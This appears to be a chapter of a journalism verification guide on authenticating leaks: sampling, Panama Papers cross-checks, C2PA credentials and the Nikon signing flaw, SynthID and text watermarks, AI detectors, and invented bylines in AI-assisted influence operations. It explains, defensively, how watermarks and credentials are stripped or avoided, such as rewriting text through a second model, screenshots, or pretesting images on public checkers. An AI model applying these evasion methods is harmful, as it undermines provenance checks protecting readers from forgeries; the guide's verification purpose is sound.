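A newsroom that can't read a whole collection closely may check a random sample. If a share q of the files is forged and the reporter checks n files, the chance that she picks no forgeries is about (1 − q)^n. The utility's drive has 5 forgeries in 10,000 files, so q is 0.0005. If she checks 300 files, the chance of missing all five forgeries is 0.9995^300, or about 86%, assuming she recognises every forgery she opens. If she would recognise only half of them, the chance of finding nothing wrong rises to about 93%.

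She would have to check about 4,500 files to have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the five. (The formula gives nearly 6,000 because it applies when the same file can be picked twice. The difference hardly matters for small samples.) Sampling works much better on a heavily forged collection. If a fifth of the Macron files were false, 20 random files would include at least one fake about 99% of the time.

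If all 300 of the utility's files pass, the reporter can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the drive is forged. This is good evidence that the drive came from the utility. But 1% of the drive is 100 files, and a forger may need to plant only one.

A forger will also put his fakes among the newsworthy files, while most of the drive will be invoices and staff rotas. Suppose 20 files are newsworthy and all five forgeries are among them. A file picked at random then has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being forged, while a file picked for its news value has a 1 in 4 chance. The clean sample is therefore evidence that the collection is mostly genuine, but the reporter still has to authenticate the memo behind the story separately. Similarly, verifying thousands of emails on the copy of Hunter Biden's laptop did not authenticate the "Big Guy" email.

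A reporter also cannot sample files that someone has removed. Bloomberg News (2025) tested thousands of emails to and from Epstein before reporting on them. It used cryptographic checks, metadata, public information and interviews with people involved, according to a passage quoted in *How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025). Bloomberg said only that it had strongly authenticated "a portion" of the emails and found no meaningful evidence of fakery, but it did find evidence that someone had deleted some emails.

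### Matching records in the Panama Papers

The reporters behind the Panama Papers had a far larger collection and a source who refused to meet them. *The story that rocked the world*, a history by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes how someone calling himself John Doe wrote to Bastian Obermayer of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. He eventually sent 11.5 million files from Mossack Fonseca, a Panamanian law firm that set up shell companies.

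Obermayer and Gerard Ryle, the consortium's director, already had about a million of the firm's documents from an earlier source. In Munich in 2015, they and two colleagues spent hours comparing those records with Doe's, and the records matched. This was a much stronger test than checking Doe's files against each other, because a forger would have had to know what the earlier source had supplied. The older set was less than a tenth the size of the final leak, though, and Doe kept sending files after the meeting. The comparison showed that he had access to the firm's records, but it could not authenticate every contract he sent later.

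The structure of the files made it easier to check one company at a time. Press Gazette's *Panama Papers* explains that Mossack Fonseca kept a folder for each shell company, with its emails, contracts and scanned documents. Journalists indexed the files to make them searchable. The leak also contained passports and corporate records, according to ICIJ. A reporter can compare the name and birth date in a passport with what is publicly known about a politician, and look up the company's number and founding date in an official register.

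Registers in many offshore centres could confirm that a company existed but did not publish its owners' names, which was one reason clients used those centres. To identify the owners, a reporter needed other evidence, such as a court case, another firm's records or the owner's own answer. This work was slow, and more than 100 media partners spent a year on it. *The Guardian* reported that the father of David Cameron, then Britain's prime minister, had run an offshore fund. Within days of publication, Cameron confirmed that he had once owned shares in it.

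### AI on both sides of a dump

WikiLeaks' argument about the cost of forgery no longer holds now that AI can produce years of believable, consistent everyday files. A forger can even surround a single stolen document with invented ones.

AI also makes a real archive easier to taint. Hulcoop and colleagues thought that altering stolen files carefully in a short time took a lot of resources, and that the wider campaign they uncovered would have produced material in more than a dozen languages. The forgers in Satter's case needed at most 15 days to alter one report. An AI agent could read a stolen mailbox much faster, pick out the report worth altering, and change the totals in every other file that mentions it. It would also be unlikely to make a grammatical error like the one in the Satter forgery, which left "an" in front of "news sites".

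Reporters can use the same models to read the whole drive instead of 300 files. A model can compare every mention of the March lead tests and flag a memo that nobody answered, or one whose reference number breaks the sequence. It will also flag many genuine files. Suppose it catches four of the five forgeries and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine files. The reporter then has about 204 files to examine instead of 10,000, and four of them are forged. The fifth forgery is still among the files the model didn't flag.

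The forger has the archive too, so he can run the same comparison before he releases anything and fix whatever it flags. But he can't alter a copy he doesn't have. Software could have found every change to Satter's report in seconds, but only after Satter supplied the original. For the memo on the shared drive, the reporter should look for someone on its distribution list and ask to see the copy in that person's mailbox.

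## What watermarks, content credentials and AI detectors can show

Suppose the water technician also sends a photograph of the laboratory's log, open at March, with the row for the primary school left empty. Nobody else has a copy to compare it with, and an image generator could have made the picture in seconds. The reporter can use software to look for signs of how the file was made, though this can't show whether the laboratory tested the school's water. The file may contain a content credential, which is a signed record of the device or program that made it. It may also contain a watermark, which is a signal that an AI system hides in its output. If it has neither, an AI detector can still estimate from the image or text alone whether AI produced it.

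### Content credentials

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, sets the standard for content credentials. The standard relies on hashes and signatures, as DKIM does for email. A camera that supports it saves each picture with a list of statements about the picture, such as the time and the camera model. The camera adds a hash of the image to the list and signs the list with a private key. C2PA calls the signed list a manifest. The file also contains a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms whose key it is. Checking software verifies the certificate and the signature and recomputes the hash, which no longer matches if even one pixel has changed.

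Newspapers often change a picture's pixels for good reason, such as to crop it or adjust the brightness. An editing program that supports the C2PA standard writes a new manifest, with a new hash and a description of the edit, and keeps the old manifest inside the file. An editor can then trace the edits from the published picture back to the camera, unless somebody used a program that does not support C2PA.

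A valid credential does not show that the scene in the picture was real. A forger could print a fake page of the log and photograph it with a camera that signs its photos, and the credential would still be accurate.

A missing credential is hardly evidence of anything, because credentials are easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, screenshots, resizing and changes of file format among what can remove or break them. A picture that arrives through a messaging app may have lost its credential on the way. A source may also remove it on purpose, for the same reason she might strip metadata from a memo.

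AI companies attach credentials to their output too. OpenAI began doing so with its image generator DALL·E 3 in 2024, and Anthropic's model Claude adds them to the image files it produces. If the credentials are still attached, a reporter can see at once that the picture came from an AI tool, but a forger can remove them by taking a screenshot.

### Nikon's revoked certificates

In August 2025 Nikon added C2PA signing to one of its cameras, the Z6III. Photographers requested a certificate from Nikon online and loaded it onto the camera. Within days Adam Horshack, a user of the photography forum DPReview, found a way to make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. According to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, he copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6III's memory card, then used the multiple-exposure function to combine it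 with a black frame. The black frame added nothing visible, and the Z6III signed the combined image as its own photograph.

Horshack never had Nikon's signing key. Someone who stole such a key could do more damage, because he could sign any number of invented pictures on his own computer without owning the camera. Either way, the company has to revoke the certificates, declaring that they should no longer be trusted. Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to an email to customers reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. It then revoked every certificate it had issued since the launch, including those of photographers who had done nothing wrong. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that the credentials on those pictures can no longer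 serve as proof of provenance.

Revocation also works only if the checking software checks for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported that the available tools did not do this by default. Horshack's composites failed validation once he turned on the revocation check, and he asked the developers of one popular tool to make it the default. An editor who relies on a "valid" result should find out whether the tool checked for revocation.

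Credentials are spreading faster on phones than this episode might suggest. Nikon (2024) announced plans to release the feature to some news agencies in mid-2025. The built-in camera app on Google's Pixel 10 phones attaches credentials to every photograph, and Google is extending them to video on the Pixel 8 and later models, according to 9to5Google. Phones matter more than professional cameras for tips because a whistleblower is far more likely to be carrying one. Adoption in newsrooms is harder to gauge, since OpenAI lists news organisations among those taking up the standard but does not say how many there are. For now, a newsroom that signs its own photographers' work can more easily disown fakes that carry its name, but gets little help with pictures from strangers.

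### SynthID in pictures and sound

Google DeepMind developed SynthID, the most widely used watermark for images. One neural network changes the pixels by amounts too small for people to notice. A second network, trained together with the first, learns to recognise the pattern even after someone crops or compresses the picture. Because the mark is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot that would remove a content credential. But it holds much less information than a credential and doesn't include a history of edits. For audio, SynthID puts the signal in the sound's frequencies.

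In October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, described it as a way to check whether content came from Google's AI or its partners' tools. A user uploads a picture, video or audio file, and the detector reports whether it found a watermark. Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that a positive result means AI probably generated or edited the file. The detector may find nothing because the file came from a model that doesn't use SynthID, or because heavy editing has removed the signal. Google also says the detector can, very rarely, find a watermark in a file that never had one.

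Google has published accuracy figures for a closely related version of its watermark that it offers to partners. Even after the most damaging alterations the researchers tried, the detector found 99.72% of marked images and wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked ones. The next best method they tested found 83.37% of marked images. These are Google's own results, and they are not for the version behind the public website.

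Fact-checkers already use these tools. On 2 September 2026 an X account posted a picture of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, with Jeffrey Epstein. The picture displayed a case number and a document number, as though it came from the official Epstein files. The fact-checking site Lead Stories uploaded it to OpenAI's checker, which found a SynthID watermark and identified the picture as made with OpenAI's tools (*Fact Check*, 2026). Lead Stories also searched the Justice Department's Epstein files for the two numbers and found neither.

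The watermark quickly showed that the picture was AI-generated, but whoever made it had apparently not tried to hide that. It seems to have started on a Facebook account that labelled it as AI content, and the label was gone by the time others passed it off as evidence. The following month, Lead Stories found the same kind of watermark in a supposedly leaked photograph of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in front of a whiteboard plan involving Spain. Watermarks are very good at catching pictures like these, which people repost without knowing or caring where they came from. A forger preparing a false leak for a particular reporter is more likely to remove or avoid the watermark. The search for the document number would have worked even against such a forger.

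### A pattern in the choice of words

A text watermark is in the choice of words. A language model writes one word at a time. After "The laboratory", it might equally well continue with "skipped" or "missed", and it normally picks one at random. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude instead makes such choices using a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers can't see the difference, but someone with the key can check whether the choices match it. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024.

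In a simplified version of that method, the key and the preceding words give each candidate word a 0 or a 1, as unpredictably as a coin toss. The model draws two candidates according to its usual probabilities. If one has a 1 and the other a 0, it keeps the one with the 1. When the two draws are different words, the winner therefore has a 1 three times out of four. In ordinary text only about half the words do. (The published method runs many such rounds for each word, which makes the signal stronger.)

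In a watermarked 400-word complaint where the two draws differ for half of the words, the expected number of ones is 250, with 150 from the 200 open choices and 100 from the rest. Ordinary text of that length averages 200 ones, and fewer than one in a million passages would reach 250. Short texts contain too few choices for the test to be this reliable. In a 50-word note with the same share of open choices, the expected number is about 31, against an average of 25 for ordinary text, and roughly 6% of ordinary notes reach 31 by chance.

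Factual texts have the same problem. In Anthropic's example, only "Mathematica" is right after "Isaac Newton's *Principia*", so the watermark has no word choice to influence. A utility memo full of dates, sample numbers and names of schools would leave a model few such choices.

OpenAI has developed its own text watermark, textGrain, and published some test results, which Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words*. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics. After a quarter of the words had changed, the detection rate fell to 17%.

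A steep fall is likely if the scheme resembles Claude's, because changing one word also changes the numbers for the next few. If each number depends on the word itself and the four before it, replacing a random quarter of the words leaves about 24% of the numbers intact (0.75⁵). The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had published no false-positive or false-negative rates by mid-August 2026, so an editor could not judge how much weight to give its watermark.

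The Next Web also described the easiest way to remove the watermark, which is to paste the text into a second model and ask for a rewrite. Anthropic agrees that a complete rewrite removes it. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at home. A forger who does this controls the program that picks the words, so he can leave the watermark out instead of having to remove it.

### Which checker reads which mark

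No checker reads every company's marks. Text is the hardest case because each company has its own secret key, so a reporter with a suspicious memo would need access to several detectors. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists media organisations and fact-checkers among those that can apply to use the company's detector. OpenAI considers applications from researchers and expert organisations case by case, and has kept its detector off the public web because of the risk of false positives and false negatives.

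| Checker | What it reads | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID Detector | SynthID in images, video and audio from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Anyone who signs in, within daily limits |
| OpenAI's Verify | SynthID and content credentials in images, audio files and PDFs from OpenAI's tools | Anyone |
| OpenAI's text detector | Watermarks in text from OpenAI's models | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
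| Claude Content Checker | Content credentials on files from Claude | Anyone |
| Claude's text watermark detector | Watermarks in text from Claude | Eligible organisations, including newsrooms |

More companies are using SynthID. 9to5Google also names the voice company ElevenLabs as a partner, although its logo was not among the four on Google's detector in October.

Reporters who use public checkers have to hand confidential files to a technology company. Google deletes uploads after returning the result but keeps a kind of fingerprint of each file for 24 hours. That may be acceptable for a picture already circulating on X, but much less so for a leak about Google. Forgers can also use public checkers to test a picture before sending it to a newspaper, blurring or resizing it until the detector no longer finds a mark.

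### What a missing mark is worth

A reporter who finds no watermark in the photograph of the log has learned very little about whether it is fake. Suppose a newspaper receives 100 suspect images, of which 50 are fake, and its checkers can read a watermark in 20 of the fakes. Of the 80 images with no readable watermark, 30 are fake. Finding no watermark therefore lowers the chance that an image is fake only from 50% to 37.5%.

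More generally, if a share p of the images is fake and a share r of the fakes carries a readable mark, the chance that an unmarked image is fake is p(1 − r) / (1 − pr). Here p is 0.5 and r is 0.4. If AI companies marked so much of their output that r rose to 0.9, an unmarked image would have about a 9% chance of being fake. But r is an average over all forgers. For forgers who check their images for marks before sending them, r is zero, so a clean result leaves the chance at p.

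Finding a watermark is far stronger evidence than not finding one. At the 0.1% false-positive rate in Google's paper, each batch would produce 400 correct detections, and the 50 genuine images would cause a false alarm in only about one batch in twenty. That is why the watermark in the Uber Eats badge was so useful to Casey Newton.

### Marking duties in law

European law now partly determines how many fakes carry a mark. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026, a deadline that has now passed, as Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me* explains. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according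 to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Article 50 exempts tools that only assist with editing and don't substantially change what the user put in.

A voluntary EU Code of Practice sets out how to comply. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes its two parts, one for companies that provide AI systems and one for those that use them. Anthropic counted around 190 signatories. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* notes that the Code's marking requirement applies only to text of more than 200 tokens, and the forged memo about the school could easily be shorter than that. Signatories have to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki's *EU AI Act December 2 2026 legacy systems watermarking grace period expiry*. If they manage it, a reporter will no longer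 need a separate application for each company.

Newsrooms and other organisations that use AI must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. CEPA's *AI's Rubberstamp* describes an exception for content that has had genuine human review or editorial control, which should cover most of what a properly edited newspaper prints. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* points out that a hidden watermark can't replace a label on a deepfake, because readers can't see the watermark.

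The United States has no federal requirement to mark AI-generated content. California requires large providers to embed disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not in text, while China requires both visible and hidden marks. Companies also apply the European rule differently. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide, but OpenAI announced in October that it would mark ChatGPT's text by default only for eligible users in the EU. Someone in the United States who used ChatGPT to write a false tip would therefore probably leave no watermark in it. The Code requires providers to forbid users to remove marks, but someone willing to forge a government document is unlikely to obey terms of service.

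### AI detectors and the "top secret" memo

An AI detector works without a key or any help from the company whose model wrote the text. Its developers train a classifier on many human and machine examples to find features that tend to separate them. In text, these include habits of phrasing. Anthropic mentions AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly" and of sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y". In images, they may include unusual noise or texture. The detector then scores how closely a new file resembles the AI examples, usually as a percentage, so a score of 97% does not mean that the document has a 97% chance of being forged.

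A detector's flags are less reliable when little of the incoming material is AI-made. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. If 100 of 1,000 messages are AI-written, it flags 90 of them and 18 human ones, so one flag in six is wrong. If only 20 are AI-written, it flags 18 of them and about 20 human ones, so most of its flags are wrong. Error rates measured on student essays may also not hold for laboratory memos, which are formulaic whoever writes them. A reporter can check the false-alarm rate by running the detector on the utility's memos from 2015, since no chatbot could have written them and any flag would be an error.

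In June 2026 fact-checkers tried four tools on one forged document. Accounts on X were sharing an image of what they called a classified memo from India's defence ministry, and a senior correspondent at the Pakistani broadcaster Geo News shared it too. According to the memo, India was considering new military action across the Line of Control in Kashmir, called "Operation Sindoor 2.0". The Express Tribune's *Fact-check* (2026), written by the project iVerify Pakistan, reports scores of 61%, 75%, 96% and 97% from the four tools.

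Those four numbers don't all measure the same thing, even though they appear to agree. The tool that gave 97% rated the image as AI-generated. The ones that gave 75% and 61% rated it as "modified" and "doctored", and someone who crops a genuine memo or draws an arrow on it has also modified it. Averaging the four would be meaningless. They also aren't four independent pieces of evidence, because different detectors may react to the same feature of the same compressed picture.

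The fact-checkers also found plainer clues by reading the memo. It was marked "TOPSECRET", without a space. It used the American spelling "favorable", although Indian officials write British English, and it left out "the" before "Line of Control". The classification mark is the strongest clue, because a ministry prints it on every secret paper and a reporter can compare it with the mark on genuine ones. A tired official could make the other two mistakes. All three suggest the memo was forged, but they don't show that AI wrote it, since a language model asked for an official memo would seldom leave out "the".

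The remaining evidence was weaker than it looked. iVerify found no report of the memo in credible news outlets, but a real leak might also have gone unreported on its first day. An Indian government agency declared the memo AI-generated, but the agency might have said the same of a real plan. The memo is still very probably a forgery. A defence reporter with a few genuine ministry papers to compare it with could have reached that conclusion without any of the four scores, and explained it to readers.

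Detectors have particular trouble with pictures that are mostly real. Henk van Ess, a verification specialist, describes photographs that are authentic except for one detail, such as the badge on a soldier's uniform. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports his view that a newsroom will probably fail if it relies only on a detector or only on old-fashioned detective work. In the photograph of the log, a forger would need to erase only one line of handwriting. The desk, the binding and the other entries would be real, so a detector's score for the whole picture might stay low. Another photograph of the same page would reveal the change immediately.

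### True documents made with AI

Even a perfect detector would only show that AI had helped to make a file. Suppose a newspaper receives tips from 100 strangers, 50 of them hoaxers, and that 40 of the hoaxers and 25 of the sincere senders used a chatbot to write theirs. The detector would flag exactly those 65 tips, and 40 of them, or about 62%, would be hoaxes, compared with 50% of all the tips. If the newspaper threw away all 65, it would lose half of its honest sources.

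Some of those sources have good reasons to use AI. Besides disguising her style with a chatbot, the technician may write in Polish, her first language, and have Claude translate. Anthropic explains that a translation carries the watermark throughout because Claude chooses every word, even though the account is entirely hers. Light proofreading leaves much less of a trace, often too little to detect. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised a similar concern about publicists, whose press releases could acquire an AI mark after Claude only tidied or translated them.

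The same is true of documents and photographs. If the manager drafted his complaint with a chatbot, the genuine memo contains a watermark, while a forgery typed by hand does not. A SynthID mark in the photograph of the log may mean that a generator invented the page, or that the technician used an AI tool to sharpen a blurred picture.

So the reporter should treat a mark as a reason to ask how the file was made. If the technician says she sharpened the picture, she should still have the original on her phone. If she says she translated her message, she can send the Polish text, and the reporter can have someone else translate it to check whether Claude added anything. A hoaxer could generate a Polish original too, so the reporter should also ask for the school's sample number.

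## Invented freelancers, experts and opinion writers

An editor who buys a freelance article often knows the writer only from emails. In 2025 and 2026, several well-known publications ran articles credited to writers who did not exist, or written by someone using a working journalist's name. A few simple checks would probably have exposed these false bylines, but no single check would have caught them all.

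### How a false contributor passes

A fake contributor starts with a pitch that suits the publication. Mina reports that the operators of an Iranian campaign asked ChatGPT to judge their drafts against a particular outlet's submission guidelines. ChatGPT suggested changes and wrote a covering email to the editor.

An interested editor will usually look the writer up. The Iranian operators had prepared for this with biographies, at least one written by ChatGPT, and accounts on several social networks. The search may also turn up earlier articles, which journalists call clips. Clips are the most persuasive evidence, because another newsroom seems to have checked the writer already. Everything else happens by email, as it does with many honest freelancers.

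A writer's clips are weaker evidence than they look, because a false contributor can keep pitching until an outlet accepts. Suppose 20 outlets each reject 90% of false writers. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A language model cuts the time needed to write 20 tailored pitches from weeks to an afternoon. The next editor sees the published article but not the refusals. If that clip reassures later editors enough that they reject only 70%, another 20 pitches will produce about six more articles.

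### Margaux Blanchard's missing interviewees

In early August 2025, a freelancer named Margaux Blanchard sent a pitch to Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new reportage magazine called Dispatch. She offered to write about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained on human remains. Furedi thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT but was otherwise perfect for his magazine. Tobitt (2025) recounts the exchange in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*.

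Furedi could find nothing online about Gravemont, a town that does not exist, and asked Blanchard how she had heard of it. She replied that the place "doesn't advertise itself" and said she had pieced the story together from public records requests, former trainees and conference materials, none of which named the town in print. That would have explained why his searches found nothing. Furedi then asked to see the records requests. She ignored this and asked for five to seven days in Gravemont and a fee of £500.

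Press Gazette found at least six publications that had run Blanchard's work since April. Most of the articles included quotes from named people whom its reporter could not trace. *Wired*'s story about couples who held their weddings in Minecraft and other online worlds cited Jessica Hu, a 34-year-old Chicago officiant supposedly well known for such ceremonies. Someone with that reputation should be easy to find online, even though many real people are not. A feature on Disneyland fans on the website SFGate included Kayla Reed, described as a content creator with over 100,000 followers, but the first match Tobitt found for that name had 230.

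*Wired* did not call the people quoted in the story. The magazine later admitted that the story "did not go through a proper fact-check process" and that no senior editor had given it a final edit, according to Press Gazette. If a fact-checker had asked for Hu's contact details, Blanchard might have supplied a false number answered by an accomplice, but would have needed an accomplice, or at least a convincing voice, for every person in the article.

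Business Insider had a harder problem because Blanchard sold it two first-person essays, one about working remotely as a parent and one about having her first child at 45. The writer is the only source for such essays. An editor could have asked to speak to someone who knew her, but few editors would do that for a piece about parenthood. After removing both essays, the site took down more first-person pieces by other authors because it doubted they were true.

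*Wired* became suspicious only after publication, when Blanchard could not supply enough information for its payments system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles* quotes the magazine's account. An editor ran the story through two AI detectors, and both rated it as likely to be human-written. *Wired* removed the article two weeks after publication, with a note saying it did not meet editorial standards. The note gave other editors no reason to suspect fraud, so Blanchard could still use her other published articles to win work. In August she sent Furedi the Disneyland feature as an example of her writing. *Wired* published a frank explanation only after Press Gazette had exposed her.

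Furedi believes a fake writer can get away with opinion pieces and articles about the internet, but not with reporting that requires going somewhere and talking to people. The Disneyland feature suggests he is too optimistic, since the place was real and apparently only the people were invented. He caught Blanchard because she had also made up the town.

Nobody has established who she was. A person using the name Andrew Frelon claimed to be behind an X account that had protested her innocence, but anyone can open an account in an invented writer's name. The motive may have been money. *Wired* pays at least about $2,500 for long narrative reporting, though this article may not have qualified. The British site Naked Politics paid £75. An editor at the London newspaper City AM traced a different fake freelancer, who also used AI and a pseudonym, to Nairobi.

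### The borrowed name at *Science*

In June 2026, *Science* published an article on how the heartbeat affects the brain under the byline of Caroline Williams, an established British freelance journalist. An impostor had written it, using her name and clips. Tom Zeller Jr., who runs the science magazine *Undark*, describes the case in *Columbia Journalism Review*. John Travis, the managing news editor of *Science*, told Zeller that his team and the people interviewed for the article had dealt with the writer only by email.

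The article was accurate and its interviewees were real, so calling them would have revealed only that the reporter preferred email. Looking up Williams would have made the impostor seem more trustworthy, because a search confirmed her long career. Blanchard, by contrast, had only a few months of clips and no trace elsewhere.

*Science* needed to write to Williams at an address the sender had not supplied. Editors at several other science magazines separately contacted her about suspicious emails in her name, and she posted a warning with screenshots on LinkedIn. An editor at *Science* saw it in mid-September and recognised the problem. The magazine removed the article three months after publishing it. Pangram, an AI detector, later indicated that the impostor had relied heavily on AI for the pitch and first draft.

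*Undark* also received a pitch from the impostor. It declined, but Zeller admits that his staff hadn't noticed the fraud and just didn't think the idea was right for them. A refusal like that protects a magazine only by luck, and it doesn't alert other publications to the fraud.

Readers of *Science* and the scientists who answered the questions were wrong about who the writer was, though the readers had not learned anything false about hearts or brains. Williams was hurt most. She told Zeller she had no idea how many editors now had her on a mental list of people to avoid.

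### Seven columnists and a trusted supplier

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had acted against two influence operations. It named the Iranian one Bogus Bylines. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the operators wrote their instructions in Persian and hid their location with VPNs. They invented seven authors, most of them supposedly American, and placed almost 100 articles in real publications between July 2025 and October 2026. Most of the articles were about international politics, the Middle East and the conflict between the United States and Iran.

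Press accounts of OpenAI's findings disagree about the number of publications. Iran Journal gives about a dozen and Mina more than a dozen. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising *The Washington Post*, gives at least 20 and describes them as American, although one of them, Middle East Monitor, is based in Britain. Syndication may explain part of the difference, since one column can appear on several sites and some counts may exclude the copies.

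The publications had very different procedures. Daily Kos, an American political site, hosted one of the authors in its community section, where anyone can post without prior review. Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 articles by four of the authors, according to an NBC News count cited in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* lists other publications, including International Policy Digest, Eurasia Review and Common Dreams.

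Mina describes how David Adlerstein, publisher of the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly newspaper in Florida, received a column from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied him with material for years. The column warned Americans about the consequences of the war and carried the byline of Ervin B. Hoskins, a freelance writer. Adlerstein found it thoughtful and did not check the author because he trusted PeaceVoice. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception either.

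Adlerstein's decision was reasonable for a small weekly, which buys or accepts syndicated material partly to save work. It also left any identity check to PeaceVoice. If none of a supplier's 50 client papers repeats the check, one mistake by the supplier can put an invented writer's column in all of them.

Two of Hoskins's social media accounts displayed location information that pointed to Iran. This isn't proof, since an American freelance writer can travel, but his biography gave no reason for him to be there. Another of the names, Michael Harrison, had come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian influence campaign.

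Fact-checking would have helped little. As Mina points out, an article can make a legitimate criticism of American policy while hiding who prepared it. A column also contains relatively few checkable claims. Readers judge it partly by who wrote it, and they would take an American's warning to other Americans differently from the same words written by a contractor in Iran.

The method is older than ChatGPT. OpenAI compared the seven authors to "Alice Donovan", a journalist invented by a Russian campaign in 2017. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI gave the Iranian operators authentic-sounding English, which such a group would have found much harder to produce a few years earlier. OpenAI found that the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm hired to run it, but could not identify the firm, so it is unclear whether the Iranian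 government was the client.

The size of the audience is also uncertain. One outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but that doesn't show how many people read them. OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August, but at least one article appeared in October, so the operators either had already submitted pieces to editors or had found another tool. OpenAI detected the operators because they used its product, and could not have detected them this way if they had run a model on their own computers.

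### Experts on request

A reporter on the water story may want a toxicologist to explain what lead does to children. She can post a request on a platform such as Qwoted or ResponseSource, which passes journalists' questions to publicists, and choose among the answers an hour later. In 2025 Press Gazette found that major outlets had quoted "experts" whose answers came from AI. Tobitt says some of these people had no expertise in the subject and names that may have been fake. The brand behind them got a mention and sometimes a link, which helps its website rank higher in search results.

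Inventing an expert is easier than inventing a freelancer, because the expert only has to supply two good sentences. Those sentences are often correct, since a language model can explain clearly why, for example, lead is bad for children. Readers are worse off when the question calls for judgement, such as whether one missed year of lead tests put anybody in danger. The invented "toxicologist" has never handled such a case, yet the newspaper presents the answer as expert opinion.

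Professional registers help in some fields. In Britain, only people on a public register may call themselves clinical psychologists, though anyone may call themselves a psychologist. But a register shows only that a person of that name exists. To find out whether that person sent the quotation, the reporter has to ring their clinic or university, for the same reason that *Science* should have written to Williams.

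Some operations invent the institution as well. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* (Paganini, 2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles sampled from the profiles of the institute's experts were copies. A reporter could probably have found this by searching for a sentence or two online.

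The Russian half of OpenAI's October announcement is more troubling for newsrooms. The operators apparently used an invented woman named Mia Clark to control a body in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Its researchers were real people who interviewed experts and wrote reports, and the evidence indicates that they did not know they worked for a Russian group, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An editor could have met one of them and confirmed their identity without discovering the operation. Only asking who paid the salaries could have helped, and the researcher would have given a wrong answer in good faith.

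### Testing the remedies

Editors have responded by calling writers, asking for references, running payment checks and setting rules about AI. Early in 2026, *Undark* received a plainly AI-written pitch about Project 100,000, which drafted 354,000 men with low IQ scores for the Vietnam War. The editors could find no publishing record for the writer. She refused a video meeting but, after much insistence, agreed to a voice call. The editors spoke to a young woman, perhaps a child, who did not know the material in her pitch and said she was in Pakistan.

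She was a real person who had published articles elsewhere, so editors who checked only her name might have accepted her. They exposed her on the call by asking about the subject. A fake contributor can read about Project 100,000 beforehand or have a model suggest answers during the call, but a writer who has really worked on a story can also explain whom she hasn't managed to reach and which of her sources she doesn't fully believe.

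A call would have made the other deceptions harder, but might not have stopped them. Whoever wrote as Blanchard might have refused one, as the Uber Eats hoaxer refused to involve a colleague. Whoever posed as Williams would have needed to look like a journalist whose photograph editors could find, or to use software that imitated her face. The Iranian operators would have needed people or software to play seven Westerners. The added expense would have been modest, because an author who has passed one call can send the same editor twenty columns.

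Writing to a contributor at an independently found address is quicker than calling, and it would have exposed the false Williams at once. It doesn't work when the writer is invented, as Hoskins was, because every address for him led back to the people who made him up. To check that he existed, an editor would have had to find someone else who had met him.

Previous editors can help verify a freelancer, but their answers depend on the question. If Furedi had asked *Wired* about Blanchard in August 2025, he could have learned that it had removed her story and why. Business Insider, asked the same week, might well have confirmed that she had written two essays for it. An editor giving a reference may have exchanged nothing but emails with the writer, so asking whether the outlet published her is less useful than asking whether anyone there has spoken to her, called her interviewees, or sent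 payment to an account in her name.

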